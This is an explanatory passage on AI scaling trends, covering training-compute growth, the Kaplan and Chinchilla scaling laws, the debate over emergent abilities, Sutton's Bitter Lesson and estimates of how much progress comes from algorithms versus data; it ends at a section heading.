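Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, also estimates that the training compute of leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% range of four to six. Bengio and colleagues use the same rate. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, gives about fourfold a year over the past decade for the largest machine learning runs of all kinds. These estimates agree about as well as one could expect, since companies now rarely publish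 the size of their runs.

Most of the growth in training compute comes from spending. Epoch AI finds that the cost of the largest runs rises by a factor of 3.5 a year, while the performance per dollar of AI chips has risen by a factor of about 1.5 a year since 2023. Multiplied together, these rates imply that compute grows a little over fivefold a year.

Several things could slow this growth:

- Runs can't keep getting longer. Epoch AI found that training time has grown 1.4-fold a year and estimates that runs of more than about nine months do not make economic sense, a limit that developers would reach around 2027. If nothing else changed, fivefold growth would then fall to about 3.6-fold.
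- The leading companies have been taking a rising share of the world's chips. When Epoch AI looked at who uses AI compute, it found that the top companies could grow faster than total supply only until their share became large. The computing power of all AI chips sold per quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year.
- The money may run out. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI.

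Bengio and colleagues nonetheless judge that it is technically feasible for training compute to keep growing at current rates until about 2030. They give two figures for how much it could grow by then, 125-fold and roughly 3,000-fold. At fivefold a year, these equal three and five years of growth, so the difference seems to come mostly from the starting date.

A developer's final training runs use only part of its compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing capacity grew about 17-fold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025. In 2024, most of what the company spent on research and training went to experiments rather than final runs. In 2025, about half of its total compute went to serving users.

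### The scaling law

Developers pay for larger runs partly because they can predict the effect on the loss. For a fixed training method, the loss on new text follows a scaling law:

loss = floor + a × C^(−b)

The floor is the loss that no amount of compute would remove, because the next token is partly unpredictable. Almost any reader can finish "The capital of France is", but nobody can reliably finish "My favourite colour is". The constant a sets how far the loss is above the floor at a given amount of compute, and a better training method usually makes it smaller. The exponent b determines how quickly that gap closes as compute rises. With b = 0.18, ten times the compute multiplies the gap by 10^(−0.18), or about 0.66.

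Lower loss is useful because a model needs many different abilities to predict text well. It has to add to predict what follows "37 + 58 =", and following the argument helps it predict the end of a proof. A model can first lower its loss by learning spelling and common phrases, but after that most of the remaining gains are in harder passages like these.

### Hestness and Kaplan

Hestness, Narang and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu measured such curves for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition (*Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, 2017). They trained models on subsets of each dataset, starting in some cases with about 0.1% of it and roughly doubling the size each time, and searched for the best model at each size. The experiments used about 50 years of GPU time.

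In every field tested, the error fell as a power of the amount of data. The measured exponents were between about −0.07 and −0.35, whereas theory had generally predicted −0.5 or −1. For translation, the exponent was −0.128, which means that halving the error takes about 225 times as much data, compared with four times at −0.5. Better network designs lowered the whole curve without making it steeper. The error of a translation network kept at one size levelled off as the data grew, so the researchers had to enlarge the model along with the dataset.

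Kaplan and colleagues did the same for language models on a larger scale. They trained networks with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens, and found that the loss depended strongly on size and very little on shape. A network with 6 wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrow layers. Their formula relating loss to compute had an exponent of 0.050 and set no lower limit on the loss, although they wrote that the curve must flatten eventually. Under this formula, ten times the compute lowers the loss by 11%, and halving it takes 2²⁰ (about a million) times the compute.

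"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" recommended putting most of any increase in compute (C) into a larger network, with the number of parameters (N) growing as C^0.73 and the number of training tokens (D) as C^0.27. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, fits that advice. It had 175 billion parameters but was trained on only about 300 billion tokens, fewer than two per parameter.

For years nobody could derive the exponents from theory. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) predicts the exponent for data from two measurements on the text alone: how fast the correlation between two tokens fades as the distance between them grows, and how much easier the next token becomes to guess as the preceding passage gets longer. The predictions closely matched training runs on two small text collections, but the theory still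 needs testing on the kind of corpus developers use for large models.

### Chinchilla, and why it disagreed with Kaplan

In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 models and fitted a formula with separate terms for the network and the data:

loss = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

E is the loss that would remain even with unlimited parameters and data. The second term is the loss from having too few parameters (N), and the third is the loss from having too little data (D). Since C ≈ 6ND, a developer with a fixed compute budget (C) who doubles the network has to halve the data, which shrinks the second term and increases the third. Hoffmann and colleagues found that the best balance is for N and D each to grow as the square root of C. At the sizes they studied, this came to about 20 tokens per parameter.

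DeepMind tested the rule by training Chinchilla with about the same compute as Gopher, its largest language model at the time. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, while Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60%.

*Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Tomer Porian and colleagues, 2024) reproduced Kaplan's result, then changed one thing at a time to find what had misled his group. The main causes were that Kaplan's group had left out the computation done by the network's output layer, had used the same warm-up period for short and long runs, and had not tuned the optimiser separately for each model size. Hoffmann and colleagues had suspected the learning-rate schedule, the plan for shrinking the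 size of the updates during a run, but the paper found that this was not the cause.

*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) also attributes much of the disagreement to how parameters were counted. Kaplan's group left out the embedding table, which converts tokens into lists of numbers. In one of their small models, with 2 layers and a width of 128, the table had 6.4 million parameters and the rest of the network had about 390,000. In a large one, with 48 layers and a width of 1,600, the table had only 80 million and the rest had 1.47 billion. The large model was about 230 times the size of the small one with the table included, but 3,750 times the size without it. Leaving out the table made the best network size appear to grow much faster with compute than it does.

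### Dividing a budget

Under the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, D = 20N, so C = 6 × N × 20N = 120N². For a budget of 10²⁴ FLOP:

N = √(10²⁴ / 120) ≈ 91 billion parameters

D = 20 × 91 billion ≈ 1.8 trillion tokens

If parameters and training tokens grow in equal proportion, ten times the compute raises each by a factor of √10, or about 3.2. GPT-3's training compute, about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, would have been enough to train a network of about 51 billion parameters on a trillion tokens.

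Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI re-analysed Hoffmann's data in *Chinchilla Scaling: A Replication Attempt* (2024) and corrected the fitted constants. For models that follow the 20-to-1 rule, their formula is approximately loss = 1.82 + 2,980 × C^(−0.18), and the table uses this simpler version. The last column converts the loss into the number of equally likely options that would leave a reader just as uncertain about the next token.

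| Compute (FLOP) | Parameters | Tokens | Gap to the floor | Loss | Equivalent options |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² | 9 billion | 0.18 trillion | 0.33 | 2.15 | 8.6 |
| 10²³ | 29 billion | 0.58 trillion | 0.22 | 2.04 | 7.7 |
| 10²⁴ | 91 billion | 1.8 trillion | 0.14 | 1.96 | 7.1 |
| 10²⁵ | 289 billion | 5.8 trillion | 0.09 | 1.91 | 6.8 |
| 10²⁶ | 913 billion | 18 trillion | 0.06 | 1.88 | 6.6 |

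Each row uses ten times as much compute as the one above it but lowers the loss by less. The step from 10²² to 10²³ FLOP lowers the loss by 0.11, and the step from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ lowers it by 0.03. The loss follows a power law with diminishing returns. It keeps falling as compute grows, but halving the gap between the loss and its limit takes about 47 times as much compute each time.

How much this matters in practice depends on how much ability the last few hundredths of loss add. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a post by the company's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, argues that as a model approaches the floor, smaller reductions in loss correspond to larger gains in ability. But nobody knows where the floor is. Hoffmann's group estimated it at 1.69 and Besiroglu's at 1.82 from the same experiments, and the difference is larger than the whole gap that remains at 10²⁵ FLOP in the table.

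### Why developers depart from 20 tokens per parameter

The 20-to-1 rule gives the lowest loss for a given amount of training compute. Developers also pay to run the finished model, which takes about 2N FLOP for every token it reads or writes, so they have a reason to train a smaller network for longer.

Meta, for example, trained its Llama 3 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters on the same corpus (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025, *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*). The corpus had 15 trillion tokens, which is nearly 1,900 tokens per parameter for the smallest model, about 210 for the middle one and 37 for the largest.

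Training Meta's 8-billion-parameter model on the extra tokens took about 7 × 10²³ FLOP. The corrected Chinchilla formula gives an estimate of about 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP for a 33-billion-parameter model that followed the 20-to-1 rule and reached the same loss. Meta therefore used between five and six times as much training compute to get a model that needs about a quarter as much compute to run. The savings make up for the extra training compute after users have put about 12 trillion tokens through the model, which a popular model can easily reach.

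Memory is another reason to keep models small. A commenter on the forum discussion *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws* argued that several leading models were smaller than even 2024's training budgets would justify, and that the newer server systems needed to serve larger models at scale would be ready only in 2026. Many large models are sparse, meaning each token passes through only some of the weights. For these, the N in the compute formula is the number of weights each token uses, so the ratio of tokens to total parameters can be far from 20 without waste.

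Lovelace and colleagues found that a developer with little training text gets better results from a larger network and fewer passes over the text than the standard rule recommends.

A scaling law also holds only for one way of training. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Grok 4 was pretrained on more data than any earlier model, yet testers did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5. Some observers suspect that xAI's competitors had improved their methods in ways that xAI had not.

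### Forecasting loss and forecasting abilities

Developers can forecast a large model's loss before they train it. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how OpenAI predicted GPT-4's loss, and its pass rate on a set of programming problems, from models that used 1,000 to 10,000 times less compute. Some other results did not improve steadily with size. On a test of whether a model judges a bet by its odds rather than its outcome, earlier models did worse as they got larger, but GPT-4 did well.

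Whitfill and colleagues give evidence that a broad measure of ability can also rise smoothly with compute. They used the evaluation group METR's time horizon, which is the length of software task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. Within each of the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, where the training method stays nearly the same, the logarithm of the time horizon rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, over about four orders of magnitude. The line flattened somewhat for the largest models, but less so after the researchers corrected for Meta's use of one corpus for all sizes. The evidence covers only two families, and the researchers estimated many of the time horizons from other tests.

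A forecast of average loss isn't enough to predict which abilities a model will have. OpenAI now tracks loss on its internal code, which it reports as log-perplexity, another name for the same quantity. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4 scored about 0.91 and could make good use of written reasoning steps. A model at about 0.76 began to solve open problems in mathematics. Pachocki writes that nobody could have known beforehand which abilities would appear at which score. He expects more new abilities between 0.68 and 0.70 but does not know what they will be.

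He has proposed that companies agree on limits tied to this number. That would require the number to track ability better than it has so far. The blogger thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the score hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, although the later model was far more capable. Most of that progress came from post-training, which the score does not measure. The loss then fell quickly from GPT-5.3 onwards. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve may be an artefact of the measurement, and OpenAI itself acknowledges some of the measure's limits.

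Comparing models from different companies is harder still, because companies can split text into tokens differently. If a model's total loss on a passage is 3.0, its average loss per token is 1.0 when the passage is split into three tokens and 1.5 when it is split into two. Microsoft uses the same tokenizer as OpenAI and, with permission, the same test text, so its score of 0.819 for a recent model is comparable with OpenAI's scores. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports a more basic objection from Google DeepMind researchers, that a low score does not prove a model's answers are accurate.

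### The dispute over emergent abilities

Jason Wei and colleagues, in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), called an ability emergent if small models lack it and large ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the small models' results. They listed dozens of examples. On a set of short arithmetic problems, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until about 13 billion parameters, then improved sharply.

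In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued in reply that the jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. Suppose a test asks for a ten-digit number and gives credit only if every digit is right. If a model gets each digit right with probability p, independently of the others, its expected score is p¹⁰.

| Chance of getting one digit right | Chance of getting all ten right |
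|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

The first column could rise steadily with compute while the second stays near zero and then rises sharply. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit on the arithmetic problems, the GPT-3 models improved smoothly. They also found that more than 92% of the apparently emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, appeared under one of two all-or-nothing scoring rules.

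A small drop in loss can similarly correct a model's choice of a single token. Yue, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Relative-Based Scaling Law for Neural Language Models*, note that the loss depends only on the probability of the right token and ignores how it ranks against the wrong ones. Suppose a model that always picks the most likely token gives the right token a probability of 0.30 and a wrong one 0.35, so it picks the wrong one. After more training, the probabilities might be 0.33 and 0.32. The loss on this token has fallen only from 1.20 to 1.11, but the model now picks the right token.

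Scoring does not explain everything, though. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues, in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), found that on some tasks models stayed at the level of guessing until their pretraining loss fell below a certain value, even with smoother scores. Models of different sizes with the same loss performed about equally well. Bengio and colleagues report that models also became much better at adding large numbers, without being made larger, once people prompted them to work step by step.

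Schaeffer's argument probably explains most of the published jumps, but it is less reassuring for anyone who has to plan around them. The all-or-nothing score is often the one that matters, because a program or an attack on a computer system either works or fails. Forecasting that score requires knowing in advance which component skills a task needs and measuring each of them in small models, and nobody did this for the abilities on OpenAI's list.

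### The Bitter Lesson

In March 2019, before Kaplan's paper, Richard Sutton published a short essay called *The Bitter Lesson*. Sutton is one of the founders of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for its actions. He wrote that 70 years of AI research show that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective", because computation keeps getting cheaper. He argued that researchers tend to plan as though their computing power were fixed, which would make building in human knowledge one of the few ways to improve a system. But over a period slightly longer than a typical research project, far more computation becomes available, and methods that can use it overtake the others.

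His main examples were these:

- In chess, the program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search. Researchers who had tried to program a human understanding of the game were dismayed.
- In Go, researchers spent years trying to avoid search by using human knowledge of the game, before programs succeeded through search and learning from games against themselves.
- In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract in a 1970s competition, and deep learning later continued in the same direction.
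- In vision, researchers had designed features such as SIFT by hand, and deep networks gave better results without them.

Sutton thought the lesson was bitter because built-in knowledge always helps at first and is satisfying to the researcher, but later stops helping and may get in the way. He recommended search and learning, the two kinds of method that seem to keep improving as computation grows.

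The later scaling laws support him on one point. A developer whose method has a known scaling curve can predict how much a larger training run will improve the results, whereas a researcher who builds in knowledge cannot count on the next idea working. Hestness and colleagues made the same argument in 2017, describing larger datasets and more computation as a lower-risk complement to the search for better network designs.

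### Objections to the lesson

Rodney Brooks, a robotics researcher and former director of MIT's AI laboratory, replied within a week in a post called *A Better Lesson*. He argued that the successes Sutton praised had all still taken a great deal of human ingenuity, applied in different places. People designed convolutional networks to recognise an object anywhere in a picture, rather than leaving the networks to learn this. People also assembled the training sets, which had to be far larger than anything a child needs. Brooks added that chips were improving more slowly than before, and that the cost of enormous training runs shut out most researchers.

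The history of vision and language models supports much of Brooks's argument. People built convolution into AlexNet and did a great deal of work selecting the data for ImageNet and the Olmo corpus. Brooks was only partly right about chips. Their performance per dollar has kept rising, but most of the growth in training compute has come from companies spending more, which Sutton's argument about falling costs does not cover.

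In 2020, *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, by Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google, tested this directly with an image network that drops most of the assumptions built into convolution. The network cuts a picture into square patches and treats them much like the words of a sentence. Trained on the 1.3 million pictures of the ImageNet contest, it did a few percentage points worse than convolutional networks of similar size. After training on about 300 million pictures, it matched or beat the best of them. Built-in knowledge helped when data was short but added little when data and compute were plentiful. This is close to what Sutton predicted, but his essay doesn't explain how to tell how much data and compute a new field will need, and many fields don't have 300 million examples.

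Sutton himself is unsure whether language models follow the bitter lesson. In a September 2025 interview on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, he agreed that they are a way of using massive computation, but said that they also take in a great deal of human knowledge because they learn from text that people wrote. In his view, a language model learns what a person would say, whereas an animal learns what happens when it acts. He argued that a language model has no goal in the world and gets no feedback from it to show when the model is wrong. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake language models eventually, and said that this would be another instance of the bitter lesson.

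Patel objected that imitating people could give a model a good starting point from which to learn by experience. Sutton doubted this because, in his examples, researchers who began with human knowledge had become attached to it and lost to others who began without it. Developers have since done roughly what Patel described, pretraining a model on text and then letting it practise on tasks that a program can score. Models made this way have solved open problems in mathematics, which is strong evidence that imitation is a useful start. It is still unknown whether a system that learned only from experience would do better, since nobody has built one with comparable abilities.

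## Algorithms: how much of the progress they explain

Developers can also improve a model without more data or compute by changing how they train it. In 2022 Karpathy rebuilt a digit-reading network that Yann LeCun and colleagues had published in 1989. He kept its original size but used a modern loss function, a modern optimiser and newer methods to keep it from memorising its training data, and its error rate fell by 60%. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) gives this example and tries to measure the effect of all such improvements in language models.

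### The compute-equivalent gain

A 60% fall in errors is hard to compare with a tenfold rise in compute, so researchers express improvements as equivalent increases in compute. The compute-equivalent gain of a new method is the factor by which it cuts the compute needed to reach the same performance. If the old method needs 10²³ FLOP to reach a loss of 2.04 and the new one needs 2.5 × 10²², the gain is 4. A developer who spends the full 10²³ FLOP on the new method gets roughly the model that the old method would have produced with 4 × 10²³ FLOP, which researchers call the effective compute.

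Software progress is the fall over time in the compute needed for a given ability. Many researchers call it algorithmic progress, although most measures of it also include improvements in data.

The scaling law, loss = floor + a × C^(−b), shows when a single number can describe a gain. If a new method lowers a and leaves b alone, the gain is the same at every scale:

gain = (a_old / a_new)^(1/b)

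With b = 0.18, lowering a by 10% gives a gain of (1/0.9)^(1/0.18), or about 1.8. If the new method also raises b, its loss falls faster as compute grows, so the gain increases with scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) therefore defines the gain as a function f(C). Training with the new method on C / f(C) FLOP reaches the same loss as training with the old method on C FLOP. Most earlier researchers assumed f(C) was constant.

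### Estimates from past models

The most direct way to measure algorithmic progress is to pick a level of performance and see how much compute later models need to reach it. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown did this in 2020 for AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet. They re-implemented popular open-source networks and found that the compute needed fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, from about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP for AlexNet to about 10¹⁶ for a 2019 network. Efficiency therefore rose 1.7-fold a year, which halved the compute needed about every 15 months.

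Few researchers have retrained language models to an old standard in this way. Ho and colleagues instead fitted a formula to published results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, all with known scores on Wikipedia text or on the Penn Treebank, an older test collection. They took the Chinchilla formula, usually without its floor, and added the passage of time:

loss = A / (N × e^(gY))^α + B / (D × e^(hY))^β

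Y is the number of years since a starting date, and g and h are the rates at which each parameter and each training token become more useful. A later model therefore behaves like an early one with more parameters, trained on more text. Effective compute is proportional to the product of the effective numbers of parameters and tokens, so if each of these doubled every 16 months, effective compute would double every eight.

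The fitted halving time was 8.4 months, with a 95% range of 4.5 to 14.3. Ho and colleagues extrapolated the trend from 2014 to 2023 and got a total gain of about 22,000-fold, or just over 14 halvings. They warned that no comparison within their data showed a gain of even 10,000-fold.

Their formula assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given date. Parker Whitfill argued in 2025 that this assumption can bias the result. Suppose one lab has better methods than a rival and matches the rival's model in the same year with a tenth of the compute. A formula fitted to such pairs gives too little weight to compute and too much to time, so it overstates software progress. If the labs with the best methods also have the most chips, the formula understates software progress.

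Anson Ho, the first author of the 2024 study, reviewed the evidence for Epoch AI in February 2026 and called this criticism potentially devastating. He wrote that progress might be as much as nine times slower than he had estimated. If that factor applies to the halving time, a ninefold slowdown would mean a halving about every six years.

Later studies replaced loss with benchmark scores, which are closer to what users want. Any one benchmark is useful for only a few years before the best models get nearly everything right. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, solved this by putting 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a common scale. They gave each model an ability m, and each benchmark a difficulty d and a slope s, chosen to fit 1,324 known scores:

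score = σ(s × (m − d))

Here σ is the S-shaped function from Nielsen's digit network, so a model scores 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals its ability. This scale makes it possible to track the compute needed for a given ability over several generations of benchmarks. Three ways of calculating how fast this compute fell gave central estimates of 6-fold, 10-fold and 20-fold a year.

Estimates of algorithmic progress vary widely because few models have both a known training compute and comparable scores, and a line fitted to a handful of points can have almost any slope. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI's Grok 4, with similar performance and roughly a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolating from those two models alone would give a fivefold efficiency gain each month, or 5¹² (about 244 million) times a year.

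A more plausible comparison is between GPT-3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, which used about as much training compute and did far better on the multiple-choice exam MMLU. Ho derives a rate of algorithmic progress of 2-fold to 5-fold a year from this case.

Ho's best guess in that review was that software progress now runs at about 10-fold a year, with an 80% range of 2- to 50-fold. His estimate was higher than in 2024 partly because he included post-training, which the older estimates mostly leave out, and he cautioned that it could easily change. He also had trouble reconciling it with the similarity between older and newer models. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, came out almost six years after GPT-2, so progress of 10-fold a year would imply about a million-fold improvement, yet the two have broadly similar designs. Ho suggested that better data explains part of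 the difference, and that some algorithms become more valuable as training runs get larger.

### Removing one improvement at a time

An ablation experiment avoids the problem of comparing models from different labs, because one team trains every model. The researchers start from a modern model, replace one component with its older equivalent, and measure how much more compute they need to reach the same loss.

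Gundlach and his colleagues at MIT did this with a small Transformer of 3.6 million parameters. The Transformer is a network design built around attention. Google researchers introduced it in 2017, and nearly all language models now use it. The table gives the compute-equivalent gain of each change.

| Change | Gain |
|---|---|
| Rescale the numbers before each block of the network, not after it | 1.87 |
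| Use the optimiser AdamW, a version of Adam, in place of stochastic gradient descent | 1.67 |
| Encode each token's position by rotating its numbers, in place of adding wave patterns | 1.44 |
| Use SwiGLU, a newer function, in the small networks between attention steps | 1.17 |
| Use a simpler rescaling formula | 1.09 |
| Change how the learning rate falls during training | under 1.05 |

The team then tested whether such gains multiply, as most earlier estimates had assumed. They built a "retro" Transformer with four components from around 2017. The product of the separate gains was 3.55, but the modern Transformer was only 1.33 times as efficient as the retro one. When they compared the modern Transformer with an older kind of network, the product was 21.7 and the measured gain was 7.9.

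Gundlach and colleagues explain the shortfall by analogy with a car. A Model T engine in a modern car might perform worse than it did in a Model T, because the other parts do not suit it. Measuring each new part's contribution by putting the old part back would overestimate it.

The team also used estimates from other studies for three things they did not test: sparse networks, which send each token through only some of their weights (about 2-fold), better data (about 3-fold) and better tokenizers (about 1.6-fold). Multiplied by the measured 7.9-fold, these come to about 76-fold, far short of the 22,000-fold that the team was trying to explain.

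### Gains that grow with the size of the run

The older network in that comparison is an LSTM (long short-term memory), the standard design for language before 2017. It reads text one token at a time and carries a summary forward, while a Transformer can consult every earlier token directly. The team trained both at a range of sizes on the same web text with the same tokenizer, and fitted a scaling law to each. The exponent b was 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the modern Transformer. An LSTM therefore needs about 31,000 times the compute to halve its distance from the floor, and a Transformer needs about 1,700 times.

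Setting the two fitted curves equal shows how the Transformer's advantage depends on the compute C spent on it:

gain ∝ C^(0.093/0.067 − 1) ≈ C^0.39

The LSTM needed 7.9 times the Transformer's compute to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times to reach a loss of 4.4. This gain grows by a factor of about 2.4 with each tenfold increase in compute, and extending the curves to the largest runs of 2017 gives a gain of about 77. The retro Transformer's scaling exponent, 0.089, was close to the modern one's, so the small changes in the table barely changed how Transformers scale.

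The switch from Kaplan's advice to the Chinchilla rule also mattered more at larger scale. Once runs are large enough, following Kaplan's advice wastes more compute as the budget grows. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the gain from switching using published formulas and did not measure it.

They combined these results to reconstruct progress from 2012 to 2023, using 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical amount of compute for a notable 2023 model.

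| Source of the gain | Factor | Logarithm (base 10) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352 | 2.55 | 72% |
| Kaplan's advice to the Chinchilla rule | 3.7 | 0.57 | 16% |
| Other changes | 2.6 | 0.41 | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360 | 3.53 | 100% |

The factors multiply, so their shares are calculated from their logarithms, which add. By this measure, the two changes that depend on scale account for 88% of the gain. Most of the progress that earlier studies recorded as steady invention would then have come from these two changes, whose advantage grew as developers used them in ever larger training runs.

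The explanation fits the rest of the evidence fairly well, and it makes sense of Ho's puzzle about GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. It would also mean that algorithms have helped large developers far more than small ones. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that algorithmic progress over the whole period was only about 20-fold for someone with a compute budget of 10¹⁶ FLOP.

### How far the reconstruction depends on small runs

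The largest models in the experiments had only 29 million parameters, and the LSTM runs reached about 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the reconstruction extends their curve by five orders of magnitude. At a loss of 5.3, a model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among 200 tokens, compared with seven or eight for recent large models. With such a long extrapolation, a small error in the exponents has a large effect. When the team varied the difference between the exponents by 25% in either direction, while keeping the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, the total ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold.

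The published total has also changed. The abstract that Gundlach and colleagues presented at ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, gave 6,930-fold. Ho's review discussed an earlier version whose curves, extended to 10²³ FLOP, gave more than 20,000-fold. The share attributed to the two scale-dependent changes has stayed close to 90%, which is reassuring, but it depends on the same extrapolated curves as the total.

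The exponents are uncertain. Hoffmann's Chinchilla experiments, which used a different tokenizer and different text, gave about 0.154 for Transformers. The difference between that and Gundlach's 0.093 is larger than the difference between 0.093 and the LSTM's 0.067. Using the same text for both designs removes part of this problem. But researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers and have published little on scaling LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap. Ho and colleagues had estimated the Transformer's gain at only 7.2-fold, with a 95% range of 3.3 to 45.7, although under their formula the gain was much the same at every scale.

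The dates in the comparison with the 22,000-fold estimate also don't match. Gundlach and colleagues apply the estimate to 2012–2023 and conclude that a 6.5-fold gap remains unexplained, but Ho and colleagues calculated it from 2014. At one halving every eight months, the eleven years from 2012 would give about 90,000-fold, and the unexplained gap would be nearer 30-fold. Better data is one obvious possible explanation for the gap, because Gundlach's team trained every model on the same data.

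### Better data or better algorithms

In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, the AI researcher Beren Millidge (2025) argued that most of the progress that compute does not explain comes from better data, although forecasters credit it to algorithms. He compared Alibaba's Qwen 3 (2025) with Meta's Llama 2 (2023). By his account, the two have nearly identical designs and training set-ups, yet Qwen 3 performs vastly better. Llama 2 learned mostly from lightly filtered web pages, while Qwen 3 also learned from large amounts of model-written mathematics, code and exam-style questions aimed at the abilities that developers test.

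Millidge supported this by pointing to how much labs spend on data. He put the yearly revenue of Scale AI and Surge AI, which supply labs with labelled data and expert-written examples, at about $1 billion each. He listed the reward-based training of recent models as the only algorithmic change with a massive impact, and noted that it too depends on good data. He acknowledged that his case rested on experience in the field and could be called "just vibes". To test it, he proposed training a 2022 design and a 2025 design on both 2022 and 2025 data, with the same compute each time.

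Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, took one published training recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025 and tried all 49 combinations. The recipes ranged from GPT-2's to OLMo 2's, and the collections from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages linked on Reddit, to the heavily filtered UltraFineWeb. They chose the best network size for each combination and measured performance on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy, mostly multiple-choice tests.

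At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the improvement in data was worth a 12.0-fold gain and the improvement in recipes 3.7-fold. That supports Millidge, but Patel and Han give several reasons to expect a different balance in a large model:

- A small network has little capacity to spare, so poor text harms it more. A large one may do better with more text of lower average quality, especially as filtering hard leaves so little that the developer has to repeat it many times.
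- Much research on network design has served to keep very large training runs stable and within memory. That work makes more compute usable, and it hardly shows in a comparison between small runs.
- The tests reward knowledge of ordinary English prose. The Pile, a 2020 collection rich in research papers, legal opinions and computer code, came out worse than OpenWebText, and a test of programming might have reversed that result.

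The gains also overlap. Patel and Han report that moving from the 2019 recipe and data to the 2025 recipe and data improved efficiency 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years. That is only a third of the 44-fold that comes from multiplying 12.0 by 3.7. They describe the effects of data and recipes as mostly independent, since adding the two together explains 88% of the variation in test scores across the grid, but effects that add in test scores do not necessarily multiply in compute savings.

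The share of progress credited to data also depends on the measure. Gundlach's team scored its models by their loss on one kind of web text. A reader objected, in *I don’t think it helps support the idea that it’s data and not algorithms*, that better data is especially likely to show up in performance on later tasks. Studies that track loss will therefore tend to find less progress from data than studies that track benchmarks, even when both are accurate.

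### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition that began in 2024, gives a clearer view of algorithmic progress alone because all entrants use the same training data and eight Nvidia H100 GPUs. They compete to train a language model about the size of the smallest GPT-2 to a loss of 3.28 on FineWeb text in the shortest time. Every record comes with its code and training curves.

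Gundlach used AI models to sort the changes in the competition's records into categories and to estimate the FLOP each run used. Changes to the network's design contributed most. Nearly all the saving in time came from using fewer FLOP, and running the chips more efficiently added only about 1.1-fold. The total gain was roughly 30-fold. Gundlach treats the competition's baseline as equivalent to the methods of 2019, so the gain is spread over seven years and works out to about 1.6-fold a year.

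This matches the 1.58-fold a year that his team's reconstruction implies for runs of about 10¹⁸ FLOP, but only because the reconstruction also includes the arrival of the Transformer, which came before the speedrun's starting point. Over 2019 to 2023, the years both cover, the reconstruction gives a gain of 2.85-fold and the speedrun trend 6.77-fold.

Gundlach suspects that some of the speedrun's tricks work only at one scale or only on this contest, and the competition's founder has said that some are unlikely to carry over to larger models. But entrants found gains of similar size in a separate contest for a model nearly three times as large. Gundlach roughly estimates that including better data and better use of it would add another 10-fold gain since GPT-2 and bring the rate to about 2.2-fold a year.

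He attributes much of the 10-fold gain to training on new text instead of repeating old text, and to matching the amount of text to the size of the network. He estimates the gain from better text alone at 2-fold to 4-fold, so he does not conclude that most progress comes from better data. He is more sympathetic to Millidge's view for specialised tests such as FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems.

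### The falling cost of GPT-2

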